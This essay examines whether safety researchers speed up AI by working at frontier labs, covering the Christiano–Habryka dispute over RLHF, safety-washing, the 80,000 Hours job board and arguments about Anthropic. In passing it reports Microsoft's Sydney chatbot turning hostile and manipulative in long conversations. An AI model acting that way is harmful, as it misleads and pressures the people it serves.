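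Christiano's remaining argument was about another kind of overhang, a gap between what AI systems can do and what people believe they can do. In the hardware overhang described earlier, unused computing power builds up during a delay. If nobody trains the models to be useful, people underestimate them for longer and invest less. When someone closes the gap, investment grows faster, from a lower starting point, and change is more abrupt. He would much rather transformative AI arrive when training a model costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion, presumably because at $1 billion developers could still raise their spending tenfold at short notice. He also expected most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous. He thought these effects would "claw back most of the benefits" of going slower.

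Suppose that without RLHF, investors would have recognized AI's potential ten weeks later, and that faster growth afterwards would have made up seven of those weeks. Powerful AI would then arrive only three weeks later. Researchers would also have seven fewer weeks between those two events, the period when Christiano expects their work to be most productive.

The size of the rebound depends on what accumulates during the delay. Chips that factories would have built anyway are ready whenever a developer wants them. But if investors never committed the money, there are fewer chips and trained engineers, and late starters need time to catch up. One commenter on the post raised a different objection, that more advanced AI would help reckless developers as well as safety researchers.

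The overhang argument is also in tension with the claim that others would have developed RLHF. If others would have developed it within weeks, safety researchers who avoided the work would have delayed it very little, and almost no overhang could have built up. Someone who doubts one argument can still rely on the other, but can't give both full weight.

### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, raised OpenAI's valuation, and led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, most of which he attributed to RLHF.

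He rejected the claim that others would have done the same. He wrote that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no other capabilities-focused lab except Anthropic had set up its own RLHF training. He did not count Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

Habryka also remembered earlier conversations in which people working on RLHF had said that the work might well not happen without them, and that it would not remove a commercial bottleneck. That made it hard for them to claim afterwards that it had been bound to happen. Christiano answered that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF eventually, and that his team did it early, before it was commercially important, to get started on the next problem. He thought others would have done it once it became commercially important. His position is consistent, but it requires the safety benefit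 to come early and the commercial benefit to come late.

Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about who counts as a second discoverer. Christiano believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have held back if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would remove a commercial bottleneck. As evidence, Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano.

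Each of them is right about a different comparison. Schulman might well have done the work if Christiano alone had stayed away. But if everyone who worried about AI risk had stayed away, that might have included Schulman, leaving only the unconnected teams as possible replacements.

### Comparing models with and without RLHF

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good dialogues. He attributed its success to its design as a conversational assistant, how easily anyone could try it, and the public's failure to notice how much language models had improved. He cited two earlier OpenAI models as evidence. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, and the comparisons he had seen suggested "real but modest" differences between them.

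Comparing these models doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. According to other commenters, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers rated highest, so it had already benefited from human judgements but lacked the reward model and reinforcement learning. The two models may also have started from different training data.

The InstructGPT experiments give a cleaner comparison. Ouyang and colleagues compared the finished RLHF model with one that had gone through only the supervised step, and contractors preferred the RLHF model's answers about 73 per cent of the time. This suggests that "nearly as well" overstates how well imitation works, though the improvement could still be modest, since the figure measures how often contractors preferred the answers and not by how much.

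Habryka's own test case was the chatbot that Microsoft released for its search engine Bing in February 2023. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, became hostile and manipulative in some long conversations. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had taken an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, and rushed it out with supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next best technique had given Microsoft an economically unviable product, and RLHF had mattered a great deal.

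Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, which supported the first half of Gwern's guess. The second half remained an inference from Sydney's behaviour and from what Microsoft's staff had said about its training. Unlike ChatGPT, Sydney could also search the web during a conversation, and Microsoft had prepared it in a hurry. One commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself far more than text-davinci-002, which had no RLHF either, and concluded that Microsoft had done the fine-tuning badly. Habryka found this plausible but doubted it was the full explanation. He offered to bet that if Microsoft relied on more supervised training alone, the chatbot would keep failing much more seriously than ChatGPT.

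Another commenter suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers only slightly but does much more to prevent bad ones. This would explain why Christiano saw modest differences in ordinary use while Habryka saw a large one in Sydney. If companies decide whether to release a chatbot based on its worst answers, Habryka's comparison is more relevant to investment.

### How much acceleration was at stake

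Christiano at first thought the $10 billion figure unreasonable. Habryka defended it by estimating total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that investment could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products took off. That left $50 billion to $125 billion for products to explain, of which ChatGPT would need to account for between 8 and 20 per cent. (He later accepted that he had been thinking about the statistics slightly wrongly, since the variances of independent causes add up but their effects don't.)

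Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2 to 5 per cent once he saw how broadly Habryka defined investment. They still disagreed about what that increase meant for the arrival of powerful AI.

| What would have been different | Whose estimate | Effect on the arrival of powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI 2–5% higher | Christiano | 1–2 weeks sooner, or under a week if the increase lasted one year |
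| OpenAI does not release ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks later |
| ChatGPT's overall effect | Habryka | 8–16 weeks sooner |
| Christiano's own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | a few days sooner |

Habryka's estimate is higher because he thought the extra money would go more directly towards artificial general intelligence than most AI spending does, and saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which implies that RLHF caused at least four to eight weeks of acceleration. Christiano would have attributed much less to RLHF because he thought imitation would have produced a similar product.

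Christiano called replaceability "a huge correction term" for any such figure. He preferred to ask how much money ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long. He expected people would have noticed the progress in language models by GPT-4's release at the latest. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT, so on his account much of the $10 billion would have arrived a few months later even without ChatGPT.

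The last row of the table comes from a footnote that Christiano added to the post long after publishing it. He called the numbers, which cover his part in early language-model training as well as RLHF, wild guesses. He guessed that he was among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent over those years. The two figures agree, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days. He accepted that this was a big acceleration in some sense, but he thought that even a week's difference was not a major harm, because so little work on reducing AI risk was going on each week in 2018.

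### Checking the dates

Habryka's figure of a year and a half is too short. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and released ChatGPT two and a half years later, on 30 November 2022.

The correction helps his argument, because it means rival labs went another year without releasing their own ChatGPT. OpenAI's releases don't settle whether RLHF was the only important change. The instruction-following models it sold through most of 2022 were trained by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated answers. The first model it listed as trained with a reward model and reinforcement learning was text-davinci-003, which came out only a few days before ChatGPT. RLHF and the free chat interface therefore reached the public almost together, so the timing doesn't show which of them caused the excitement. Christiano also noted that the underlying model had improved significantly since GPT-3.

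Habryka was also wrong to say that only Anthropic had followed OpenAI. DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. But Irving, who had led the early language-model work at OpenAI, had moved to DeepMind and co-wrote the Sparrow paper. DeepMind's work is weak evidence, by Habryka's own test, that someone unconnected with OpenAI would have done the same.

### What became of RLHF

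RLHF spread quickly after ChatGPT. Meta used it for its Llama 2 models in 2023, and Google and Anthropic used it for their chatbots. Researchers also found simpler or cheaper variants. Direct preference optimisation, which a Stanford team published in May 2023, trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Anthropic had already replaced many human judgements about harmful answers with an AI system's.

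This history supports Habryka's view of RLHF's commercial importance. Companies adopted it, or something derived from it, even though they had strong reasons to avoid a complicated training method. The history also fits Christiano's prediction that RLHF would become more important and that many people would then want to use it. But these companies had all seen ChatGPT succeed, so we can't infer from their decisions when they would have tried RLHF without that example.

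Reinforcement learning has since taken on a larger role, which neither of them discussed. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Labs now devote much of their training to reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other tasks where a computer can check the result without a human comparing answers. Christiano had argued that RLHF did not seem to increase the capabilities most relevant to risk. This newer training does increase them, and it uses some of the same machinery as RLHF.

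RLHF deserves only part of the credit or blame for that. Reinforcement learning is much older, and labs that wanted models to solve math problems had an obvious reason to reward correct answers. But the early RLHF teams gained experience and built tools that probably made the later work easier, and an estimate that considers only ChatGPT omits this.

### How long a discovery waits

Habryka and Christiano could agree that someone else would have developed RLHF and still disagree about the size of the acceleration, because that depends on how long the second discoverer would have taken.

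In one case, two teams made the discovery at almost the same time. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model on 2,500 human ratings of 500 summaries, then used reinforcement learning to produce summaries that people preferred to those of the best existing systems. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI published their paper the same month and described Böhm's work as concurrent. If OpenAI's team had never tried summaries, the field would still have learned in September 2019 that the approach worked.

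OpenAI's version used larger language models and many more human labels, and covered more kinds of task. Böhm and colleagues suggested that their approach could improve other kinds of generated text, but had not yet tried it. Both teams were also working two years after the 2017 paper, so the fact that they did similar work at the same time doesn't show that anyone else was about to write that paper.

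Simultaneous discovery has a long history outside AI. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that such cases are the normal pattern in science, and that many go unrecorded because researchers drop a project when someone else publishes first.

Merton's point supports the replaceability argument, since several other people may have been close to making a discovery credited to one person. But a list of double discoveries doesn't show how common they are, because nobody has a matching list of discoveries that only one person was likely to make. The delay between discoverers also varies widely. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and biologists overlooked them until 1900, when three botanists reported similar results within months.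 Mendel would have seemed replaceable in 1900, but his work had already been available for 34 years.

Modern AI moves much faster than nineteenth-century botany, and rivals responded to OpenAI's o1 within months. OpenAI described o1's training only in general terms and hid the model's full reasoning from users, but the Chinese company DeepSeek still previewed a similar model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after the o1 preview. Google followed with its own in December. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the o1 preview, DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download, with a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

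These rivals had seen o1, so it may have brought this kind of model forward by more than the ten weeks to four months they took to follow. To estimate the effect, we need to know how long they would have taken if they hadn't seen it.

### Why copying is faster

Suppose there are ten plausible ways to train a model to reason, only one of which works, and each takes a team two months to test. A team that tries them in random order needs five and a half attempts on average, or eleven months. A team that has read a paper describing the right one needs two months. If we measured only how long the team that read the paper took, we would conclude that the discovery had saved the field two months, when it had saved about eleven.

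A result helps imitators even if its method is unpublished. A manager who wouldn't risk a year of expensive computing on an uncertain idea may approve the project once a competitor shows that the idea works. Without that example, the team in the last paragraph might have started its eleven-month search a year later. Researchers who know that a solution exists are also less likely to give up after the first few failures.

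A published method saves more time, because others can learn from it which choices matter and sometimes which to avoid. DeepSeek's R1 paper described approaches that had failed. Academic groups reproduced parts of the method on small models within weeks, although OpenAI had spent much longer developing o1. Imitators can also train on an existing model's answers or hire people who helped build it, as when Irving moved to DeepMind.

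For the same reasons, the lag between the best proprietary models and the best downloadable models is a poor measure of how long it would take someone else to make the discovery. The lag also depends on how much computing power each developer has and when each chooses to release its work, and neither is evidence of who would have had the idea.

Sometimes a rival was already working toward the same discovery. DeepSeek had published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it might have reached something like R1 without OpenAI's example, though perhaps later. A safety researcher who wants to know whether her result would appear without her can look for this kind of evidence. Papers by unconnected teams that already combine the same ingredients, as Böhm's did in 2019, suggest that someone else would get the result soon. How quickly other labs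 copy her after she publishes is very weak evidence, because by then they have her paper.

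## Views on lab work that do not rely on replacement

Christiano and Habryka both asked who else would have developed RLHF, and how soon, but many people with firm views on lab work hardly consider that question. Critics say that a committed safety researcher gives a lab things the next applicant would not, such as a reputation for caution. Defenders accept that she speeds up AI but think her work does enough good to make up for it. When either side discusses what would have happened anyway, they usually mean what other companies would have done, not the next candidate for her job.

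### Looking safe and being safe

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024), Remmelt Ellen argues that a lab that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. He calls this safety-washing, and commenters took it more seriously than his other reasons.

In an exchange with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, he explained how this could do harm. If a lab caused a disaster, its staff would leave, its customers would stop paying and regulators would shut it down. Even in ordinary times, it needs outside money for salaries and computing power. His example is DeepMind, which lost $649 million in 2019 and needed Google's money to carry on. Investors, customers and regulators can all hold a lab back, but they will do so only if they think it is dangerous. Research that reassures them more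 than it reduces the danger therefore leaves the lab freer to build larger models.

Such research might still be worthwhile if it also made the models much safer, but Ellen thinks it can't. A model that anyone can use for any purpose can fail in more ways than researchers can foresee, and labs enlarge their models faster than researchers can catch up. Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices first decide what a machine is for and who will use it. He would welcome lab employees who narrowed the uses of AI models in the same way, but doubts that the labs' leaders would let them.

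In Cotton-Barratt's summary of the argument, which Ellen accepted, a safety team does much more for how safe the lab looks than for how safe it is, this is the main effect of its work, and the effect is currently bad. Cotton-Barratt agreed that the conclusion followed but doubted the premise. Imperfect control methods might work for long enough to get important safety research out of AI systems, and safety staff also influence the colleagues who build the technology. A team that monitors models for dangerous capabilities could also make outsiders more worried, early enough to act. Ellen answered that such a team is great marketing, since it tells customers that the company's systems may become very powerful. Neither gave an example of an investor or regulator who had treated a lab differently because of its safety team, so the argument depends on how plausible the mechanism seems.

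The effect of safety research on products is easier to observe. Another critic, who advises against frontier lab jobs whenever a software engineer asks, points out that labs often put methods for controlling models, such as RLHF, into their next release. Engineers can also treat a test for dangerous capabilities as a target and train models to score higher on it. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, might show them how to train models more efficiently. The critic worries that labs favour the kinds of safety research that help or excuse further scaling, but doesn't expect managers to force safety researchers onto capabilities work. The critic credits Anthropic and DeepMind with landmark safety research and is glad that it exists, but thinks one more researcher is unlikely to change much.

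### Whether a substitute would do the same for the lab

In the LessWrong discussion of Ellen's post, one commenter applied the replaceability argument to safety-washing. The commenter argued that if a worried researcher does not do the job, a less skilled and less motivated substitute will, so safety-washing will continue almost as effectively and the lab will have one fewer person who worries about catastrophe. The commenter thought this probably justified taking capabilities jobs too, because a worried engineer would do about the same work as anyone else, and colleagues might listen to them more than to a safety specialist whose job is to worry.

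The commenter may well be right about reputation for most hires. Cotton-Barratt doubted that investors and regulators would notice if a lab's safety team had no first-rate researchers. If they wouldn't, any competent team would reassure them almost as much, and *r* is close to 1 for an unknown researcher's contribution to the lab's reputation. It would be much lower for a well-known critic of the labs, because few other people could lend a lab the same credibility. So the critics' most distinctive objection applies most strongly to a small number of famous recruits.

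Ellen replied that treating this as an individual decision was limiting. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending the labs and said why, a whole community would learn that the work might be harmful. He would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" take the jobs than have the labs keep that public support. A researcher who quietly turns down an offer does little to inform the community, since hardly anyone will know.

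The philosopher Derek Shiller asked whether it would then be better if nobody at the labs worked on safety. Ellen said he would prefer the labs to leave largely ceremonial safety posts empty and admit that they were scaling recklessly, though he didn't expect them to. Shiller thought that even a ceremonial post could be useful. Its holder could keep track of what the lab was doing, talk to capabilities researchers over lunch, and be in place if the company's politics changed. Unlike an outsider, she could also become a whistleblower.

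Ellen's view depended mainly on whistleblowing. If employees exposed bad engineering practices, he would have some hope that safety staff did more good than harm. The critic who advises software engineers is less hopeful, because labs keep their most sensitive information for senior staff and a newcomer is unlikely to see it. A whistleblower also usually gets only one chance, and may wait too long for evidence that would convince the public as well as an expert.

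The same critic also identified three assumptions behind the claim "better me than the alternative": that the researcher won't do the job better than another engineer, that she will make the lab safer, and that she couldn't do more good outside it, for example in policy. The critic grants that the first may be true, but wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on someone not being too good at a job. The other two need evidence about what the researcher would do in the lab and elsewhere, which the number of applicants for her post doesn't provide.

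### The dispute over the job board

80,000 Hours runs a job board and describes the listings as handpicked for people who want to work on the world's most pressing problems. In May 2023, Ellen wrote to its staff about jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic that the board listed under AI safety. Some of them, such as IT support, technical product manager, and "prompt engineer and librarian", had little to do with safety. He feared that readers would mistake these jobs for safety work, and that the board was sending strong engineers to help the companies grow.

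Nine months later, 80,000 Hours had removed one of the jobs he had questioned, and he made his complaint public. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied that working at a lab could be the best career step for some readers, even in roles outside safety. His colleague Conor Barnes said the job board had linked its descriptions of leading AI companies to the organisation's career review after June 2023, but had accidentally lost the links a few weeks earlier. He had restored them, and 80,000 Hours had also taken down the prompt engineering job.

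One commenter asked whether a recommendation from 80,000 Hours, which people associate with doing good, improves a lab's reputation. If it does, the lab benefits from the listing even if nobody who reads it gets hired. This benefit doesn't depend on how many people apply, so replaceability is no reason to discount it.

The argument resumed in 2024, after several of OpenAI's safety staff had resigned. On LessWrong, one critic defined a genuine safety role as one in which any qualified person would increase safety faster than capabilities, and put the chance that OpenAI had such a role at roughly zero. Asked about a weaker standard, under which only 90 per cent of skilled and worried people would have to do so, the critic still said zero, but added that no job would pass. A standard that no job meets gives researchers no reason to avoid OpenAI in particular, and the critic then compared OpenAI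 with other places to work. The critic thought OpenAI was more likely than independent research to turn a researcher's work towards capabilities, because it put far more pressure on her to produce something.

Another commenter was about 55 per cent confident that a "safety" job at OpenAI had much to do with catastrophic risk, and gave it perhaps a 25 per cent chance of doing more good than harm. A third thought a newcomer would need political skill and resistance to social pressure to achieve more for safety than for capabilities, and that the lab did not hire for these qualities. The newcomer's presence would also give the whole company some legitimacy, so her research would have to do enough good to outweigh that too.

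A defender of the jobs pointed to OpenAI's published research on interpretability and on supervising models more capable than their supervisors. The defender said that most people who joined to do such work had not ended up working on products or core capabilities against their will, and that other developers could use the results even if OpenAI ignored them. The first critic then conceded that OpenAI might well pay for theoretical work that helped others, but gave less than a 5 per cent chance that it would slow production by a fifth or more to reduce catastrophic risk.

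These estimates concern the effects of the job, regardless of who holds it. The critics didn't say how often refusing a harmful job leaves it empty or filled by someone who does less damage. Without that information, they can't conclude that a researcher's refusal would make the world much safer, though they can still object that taking part is wrong in itself.

### Anthropic and the pace of the race

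In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published a playbook for reducing AI risk that included a proposal for a successful and careful AI lab. A commenter objected that such a lab would push its rivals to go faster, and said he tended to distrust the claim that others would have done the harmful thing anyway. He thought people who make this claim are usually too sure of the counterfactual, because an extra competitor has effects that nobody can calculate in advance. For example, it shows other companies that they can compete, and it may bring in more investors.

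He estimated that over the previous nine months Anthropic's existence had led to two significant product features that nobody would otherwise have released, and had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months. He attributed most of this acceleration to OpenAI, which he believed had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 early because of Anthropic. He argued that no other company was then offering models as capable as theirs, so OpenAI could have waited without fear of losing customers.

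Karnofsky thought it a big leap to infer that releasing a product some months early would bring transformative AI forward by as many months. He took press reports to mean that OpenAI had rushed out ChatGPT, which it would otherwise have released with GPT-4. If investors cared how capable the best public model was, GPT-4 would soon have brought in the money anyway, much as Christiano argued. If ChatGPT instead set off a rush in which only time limited the flow of money and talent, its early release mattered much more. Karnofsky guessed that the truth was somewhere in between. He also counted the earlier attention from politicians as partial compensation.

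Karnofsky and the commenter also disagreed about whether acceleration compounds. The commenter thought an early release would bring advanced AI forward by at least as much as the release itself was moved up, because money and talent would arrive sooner and AI would then help build better AI. Karnofsky didn't see how moving a series of events forward by three months could move the last one forward by more than three months.

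Effects on rivals are another reason for caution about such figures. 80,000 Hours notes that a faster company can speed up its rivals by making them race or by leaking ideas, but that companies also compete for the same chips, staff and investors. Some of the resources Anthropic used would have gone to OpenAI or Google. The commenter's estimate leaves this out, while Karnofsky's answer depends on how investors behave, which he could only guess. Even an accurate figure for the company would be little guide to the effect of one member of its safety team.

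### Accepting some acceleration

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that studied AI risk. In November 2025 he explained why he was joining Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its AI model, Claude, should behave. He thinks AI has at least a one in ten chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might cause the catastrophe or play an important part in it. He also thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them try to build it.

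He still thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier company can study the most capable models and publish what it finds, show the public when models behave in frightening ways, set standards for the industry and argue for regulation. He judges that these benefits outweigh Anthropic's marginal contribution to acceleration, racing and risky deployment, and he feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. In a footnote, he admits that this thought experiment might mislead, and says that anyone who tries it should also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, and many of them might be in governments or non-profits if the company didn't exist.

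Carlsmith doesn't think the decision to join Anthropic depends on whether the company is good for the world. In another footnote, he starts from a presumption against working for a harmful organisation, because as a first approximation an employee strengthens whatever it does. But a particular employee may push it in a better direction, and this can outweigh the help she gives to the rest of its work. Even then, she would have to ask whether moral rules permit the work, and whether she would want everyone who reasons as she does to make the same choice. He leaves the full calculation open and appeals to examples. He is fairly confident that some safety researchers he knows are right to work at labs, including at companies he trusts less than Anthropic. Critics who don't share that intuition have no reason to accept his conclusion, but his argument doesn't rely on anyone being replaceable.

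He does rely on replacement when he discusses companies rather than employees. He says the only viable reason for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway. He recognizes that people easily abuse this reason, and his example of a bad version is someone who adds that they want to be part of the action.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, described the same situation in an interview with Robert Wiblin that July. He thinks too many of the competitors in the AI race don't want to slow down at all, and that they would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew and would find it easier to recruit. He therefore rejects the common comparison to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. Carlsmith makes a similar point about decision theories on which we should choose as if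 we were choosing for everyone who reasons alike. Some developers would go ahead whatever anyone else did, so a cautious company can't infer their choice from its own.

When Wiblin asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped out, Karnofsky considered a broader case in which everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies. He expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", with the slowdown coming mainly from fewer people working on capabilities. Other companies would get all the investment but only some of the talent. He would like AI to arrive more slowly, all else equal, but thought losing these people would be bad overall.

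This claim is weaker than the one the replaceability argument needs. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people working on capabilities are worried about catastrophe and leave, and the companies replace 60 of them. If progress depends only on the number of people, work that would have taken five years now takes 4 per cent longer, or about two and a half months. That fits "a slight slowing down", yet each of the 100 had been speeding up the work by about three quarters of a day, and *r* is only 0.6. Karnofsky could therefore be right about the industry even if an individual's share of the acceleration is well above zero. His case for staying depends on what these people do for safety.

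He told Wiblin that a competitive company can do this by making safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, making responsible behaviour an advantage in recruiting, and using its access to powerful models to inform the world about them. He compared the first of these with Open Philanthropy's campaigns for farm animals, in which a few protesters could get a company to promise to use only cage-free eggs. He estimated that companies had kept perhaps half or more of those promises. The campaigns worked because the change was cheap. The comparison supports developing cheap safety measures, but outsiders got the promises, so it also supports putting pressure on labs from outside.

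Karnofsky has a large financial interest in the answer. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, and according to 80,000 Hours she owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours also discloses that Coefficient Giving is its largest funder. This doesn't refute the argument, but it is a reason to give less weight to his overall judgement and more to the parts others can check.

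### What 80,000 Hours and its advisers recommend

80,000 Hours rejects the replaceability argument but still thinks a frontier lab is the best place for some of its readers to work. It recommends roles aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, such as safety research, some governance work and protecting models from theft. People in these roles may have better models, more computing power and stronger colleagues than they would elsewhere. It suggests avoiding nearly all other roles unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership enough to want to help the company succeed. As a rule of thumb, it advises against work that mainly accelerates transformative AI while nobody knows how to build it safely, but it accepts that the benefits can sometimes outweigh the acceleration.

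This advice weighs a job's effects against the person's other options. 80,000 Hours is also wary of arguments like Expert 8's, that one more capabilities researcher hardly matters and that the skills she gains will later help with safety, because people can use such reasoning to justify unethical work. It recommends looking hard for another way to gain the skills, but doesn't rule the argument out, because many good plans involve some risk of harm.

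80,000 Hours approached 22 people for its anonymous advice, and eleven replied. Apart from Expert 6's remark about duplicated work, they hardly mentioned replacement. They disagreed about how much harm acceleration does and what a worried employee gets in return for contributing to it.

Expert 1 thought that a junior employee's growing skills probably do more good than her work does harm, even on fairly pessimistic views of capabilities research. But a senior employee who raises money for a lab or creates excitement about its results may speed up AI a great deal without learning much that is useful for safety. Expert 2 thought some safety work was worth doing despite its close ties to capabilities, because a complete solution would need it. Expert 8 valued safety researchers largely for their influence on the norms of their field and their employers.

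Expert 11 cared most about whether the leading labs could trust one another enough to agree on rules. On this view, a capabilities job is worth taking if the employee can honestly reduce by about 1 per cent one lab's estimate of the chance that another will betray it. A reduction of 0.1 per cent might be too small, and 10 per cent would be more than enough. Expert 11 thought that people who can't judge their own effect on these relationships should probably stay out of capabilities research.

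Expert 3 gave the clearest reason for thinking that small amounts of acceleration matter. Suppose a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without AGI to study and ten years with it, and humanity survives for five years after the first AGI. Researchers could solve half the problem in those five years, but they would need ten years before AGI to solve the other half. If AGI arrives in nine years, they run out of time, even though they work twice as fast once they have AGI to study. This directly challenges Christiano's view that the most useful work happens close to the end, because his view is a reason to worry less about acceleration only if going faster now makes that final period longer.

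Expert 9 reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning. A very talented person who chooses safety over capabilities helps twice, by speeding up safety work and by slowing capabilities work. This argument counts the full loss to capabilities and assumes that no equally talented person fills the gap. Expert 5 was more concerned about the publicity a company creates than about who fills its jobs, and wanted people worried about AI to avoid any company that publishes its advances or makes AI look so profitable that others rush into the field.

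### Can Anthropic deliver the benefits?

The defenders' case depends on a careful lab behaving differently from its rivals when it matters. Ellen quoted a warning from Habryka, who described Anthropic's plan as doing a lot of capabilities research so that better people would be in charge when AI became dangerous. He said the plan relied heavily on trust in Anthropic's leaders, and that he was only slightly better at judging their character than he had been at judging the leaders of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Without that trust, Anthropic was just another competitor. Ellen added that the company had promised investors a model ten times as capable as existing ones.

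The commenter on Karnofsky's playbook expected commercial pressure to affect Anthropic's politics as well, because a lab that needs investors and ambitious staff can't say too publicly that everyone should slow down, and so will tend to resist any rule that would slow its own progress. Karnofsky replied that big companies have often supported regulation that slows their whole industry, since such rules needn't put any of them at a disadvantage. In the discussion of Carlsmith's move, a reader observed that many Anthropic employees seemed to share his fears but that the company's lobbying didn't appear to reflect them.

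Carlsmith concedes much of this. He lists complaints from people in AI safety about Anthropic, including that it advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for handling more dangerous models) and used secret agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it. He suspects he would have pushed harder for regulation than Anthropic has. He is wary of any argument for working there that depends on the company doing something very costly to its business. He can imagine a time when it should drop out of the AI race, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

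These concessions weaken some of the benefits on his list more than others. Anthropic can publish safety research or demonstrate a dangerous behaviour without giving up much revenue, but it would cost the company more to stop training new models. Karnofsky has said that he would want to stop if a company had a model that could do unlimited harm and showed real signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would first ask what stopping would achieve, and whether other companies and governments would respond or just carry on. That may be sensible, but it gives outsiders no fixed point at which they could say that the company had broken its word. A researcher relying on the defenders' argument would do better to count only the benefits Anthropic has little reason to withhold.

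Employees may also be poor judges of these benefits. Expert 1 had seen people at capabilities labs come to believe that making AI safe would be fairly easy, and suspected that wishful thinking and conformity were partly responsible. Expert 4 warned that people could change their minds without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. One critic of OpenAI's job listings had a friend who was sure they were doing good safety work there. A few months after leaving, the friend was horrified by concerns they had previously dismissed. Carlsmith plans to keep in touch with people who disagree with Anthropic. He also decided, for now, to accept equity in the company, partly to donate some of it, though he admits he would lose money if Anthropic put safety before profit.

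### How views have changed

Karnofsky has become more favourable to careful labs. In mid-2022 he was much more negative about them because he feared the kind of acceleration his commenter described. By 2023 ChatGPT was out, and he thought one more competitor would add much less acceleration. He later wrote that this downside had continued to shrink, though he remained ambivalent. His reasoning is consistent, since an extra competitor matters less when there are already many, but it has the awkward consequence that the more acceleration there has been, the easier it becomes to excuse adding to it.

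80,000 Hours, by contrast, rewrote its review in August 2024 because the previous year's events had made it more concerned about frontier companies. OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then lost the struggle that followed. Senior safety staff had resigned, reportedly in part because their team never got the 20 per cent of computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised. In September 2026 the review still summed up its recommendation as "it's complicated", and still rejected the argument that replaceability is a reason not to worry.

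80,000 Hours has also begun to address people who already work at AI labs. *What should you do next?* tells OpenAI's staff that they have rare expertise and influence that may soon disappear. Some of them have already used their influence inside the company, by raising concerns about its political activities and getting clarifications and commitments. Others left and used what they had learned elsewhere. Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance work, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project. The advice to use influence inside the company assumes that OpenAI can't easily replace these people, because employees who were easy to replace would have little to bargain with.

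## Responsibility for harm that would have happened anyway

Even if a lab could immediately replace a safety researcher with someone just as good, many people would still think she had a reason not to help build a technology she considers dangerous. They object that the replaceability argument covers only how much the world would change if she took the job, when she may also want to know what she would be responsible for.

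### George and Jim

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George declines because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will continue its work regardless, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably push the research along faster. He admits that he wants George there partly because this other chemist's zeal worries him.

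A safety researcher may be in much the same position, apart from the poverty. She thinks nobody should be building superintelligence yet, and a friend at the lab tells her that the next candidate doesn't care about the risks.

A utilitarian judges actions by their effects on everyone's happiness. Williams expected a utilitarian to say that George should obviously take the job, and he thought this was wrong. This answer follows from what he called negative responsibility, the idea that we are just as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do ourselves. On this view, if George refuses, he is as responsible for the zealous chemist's extra progress as if he had made it himself.

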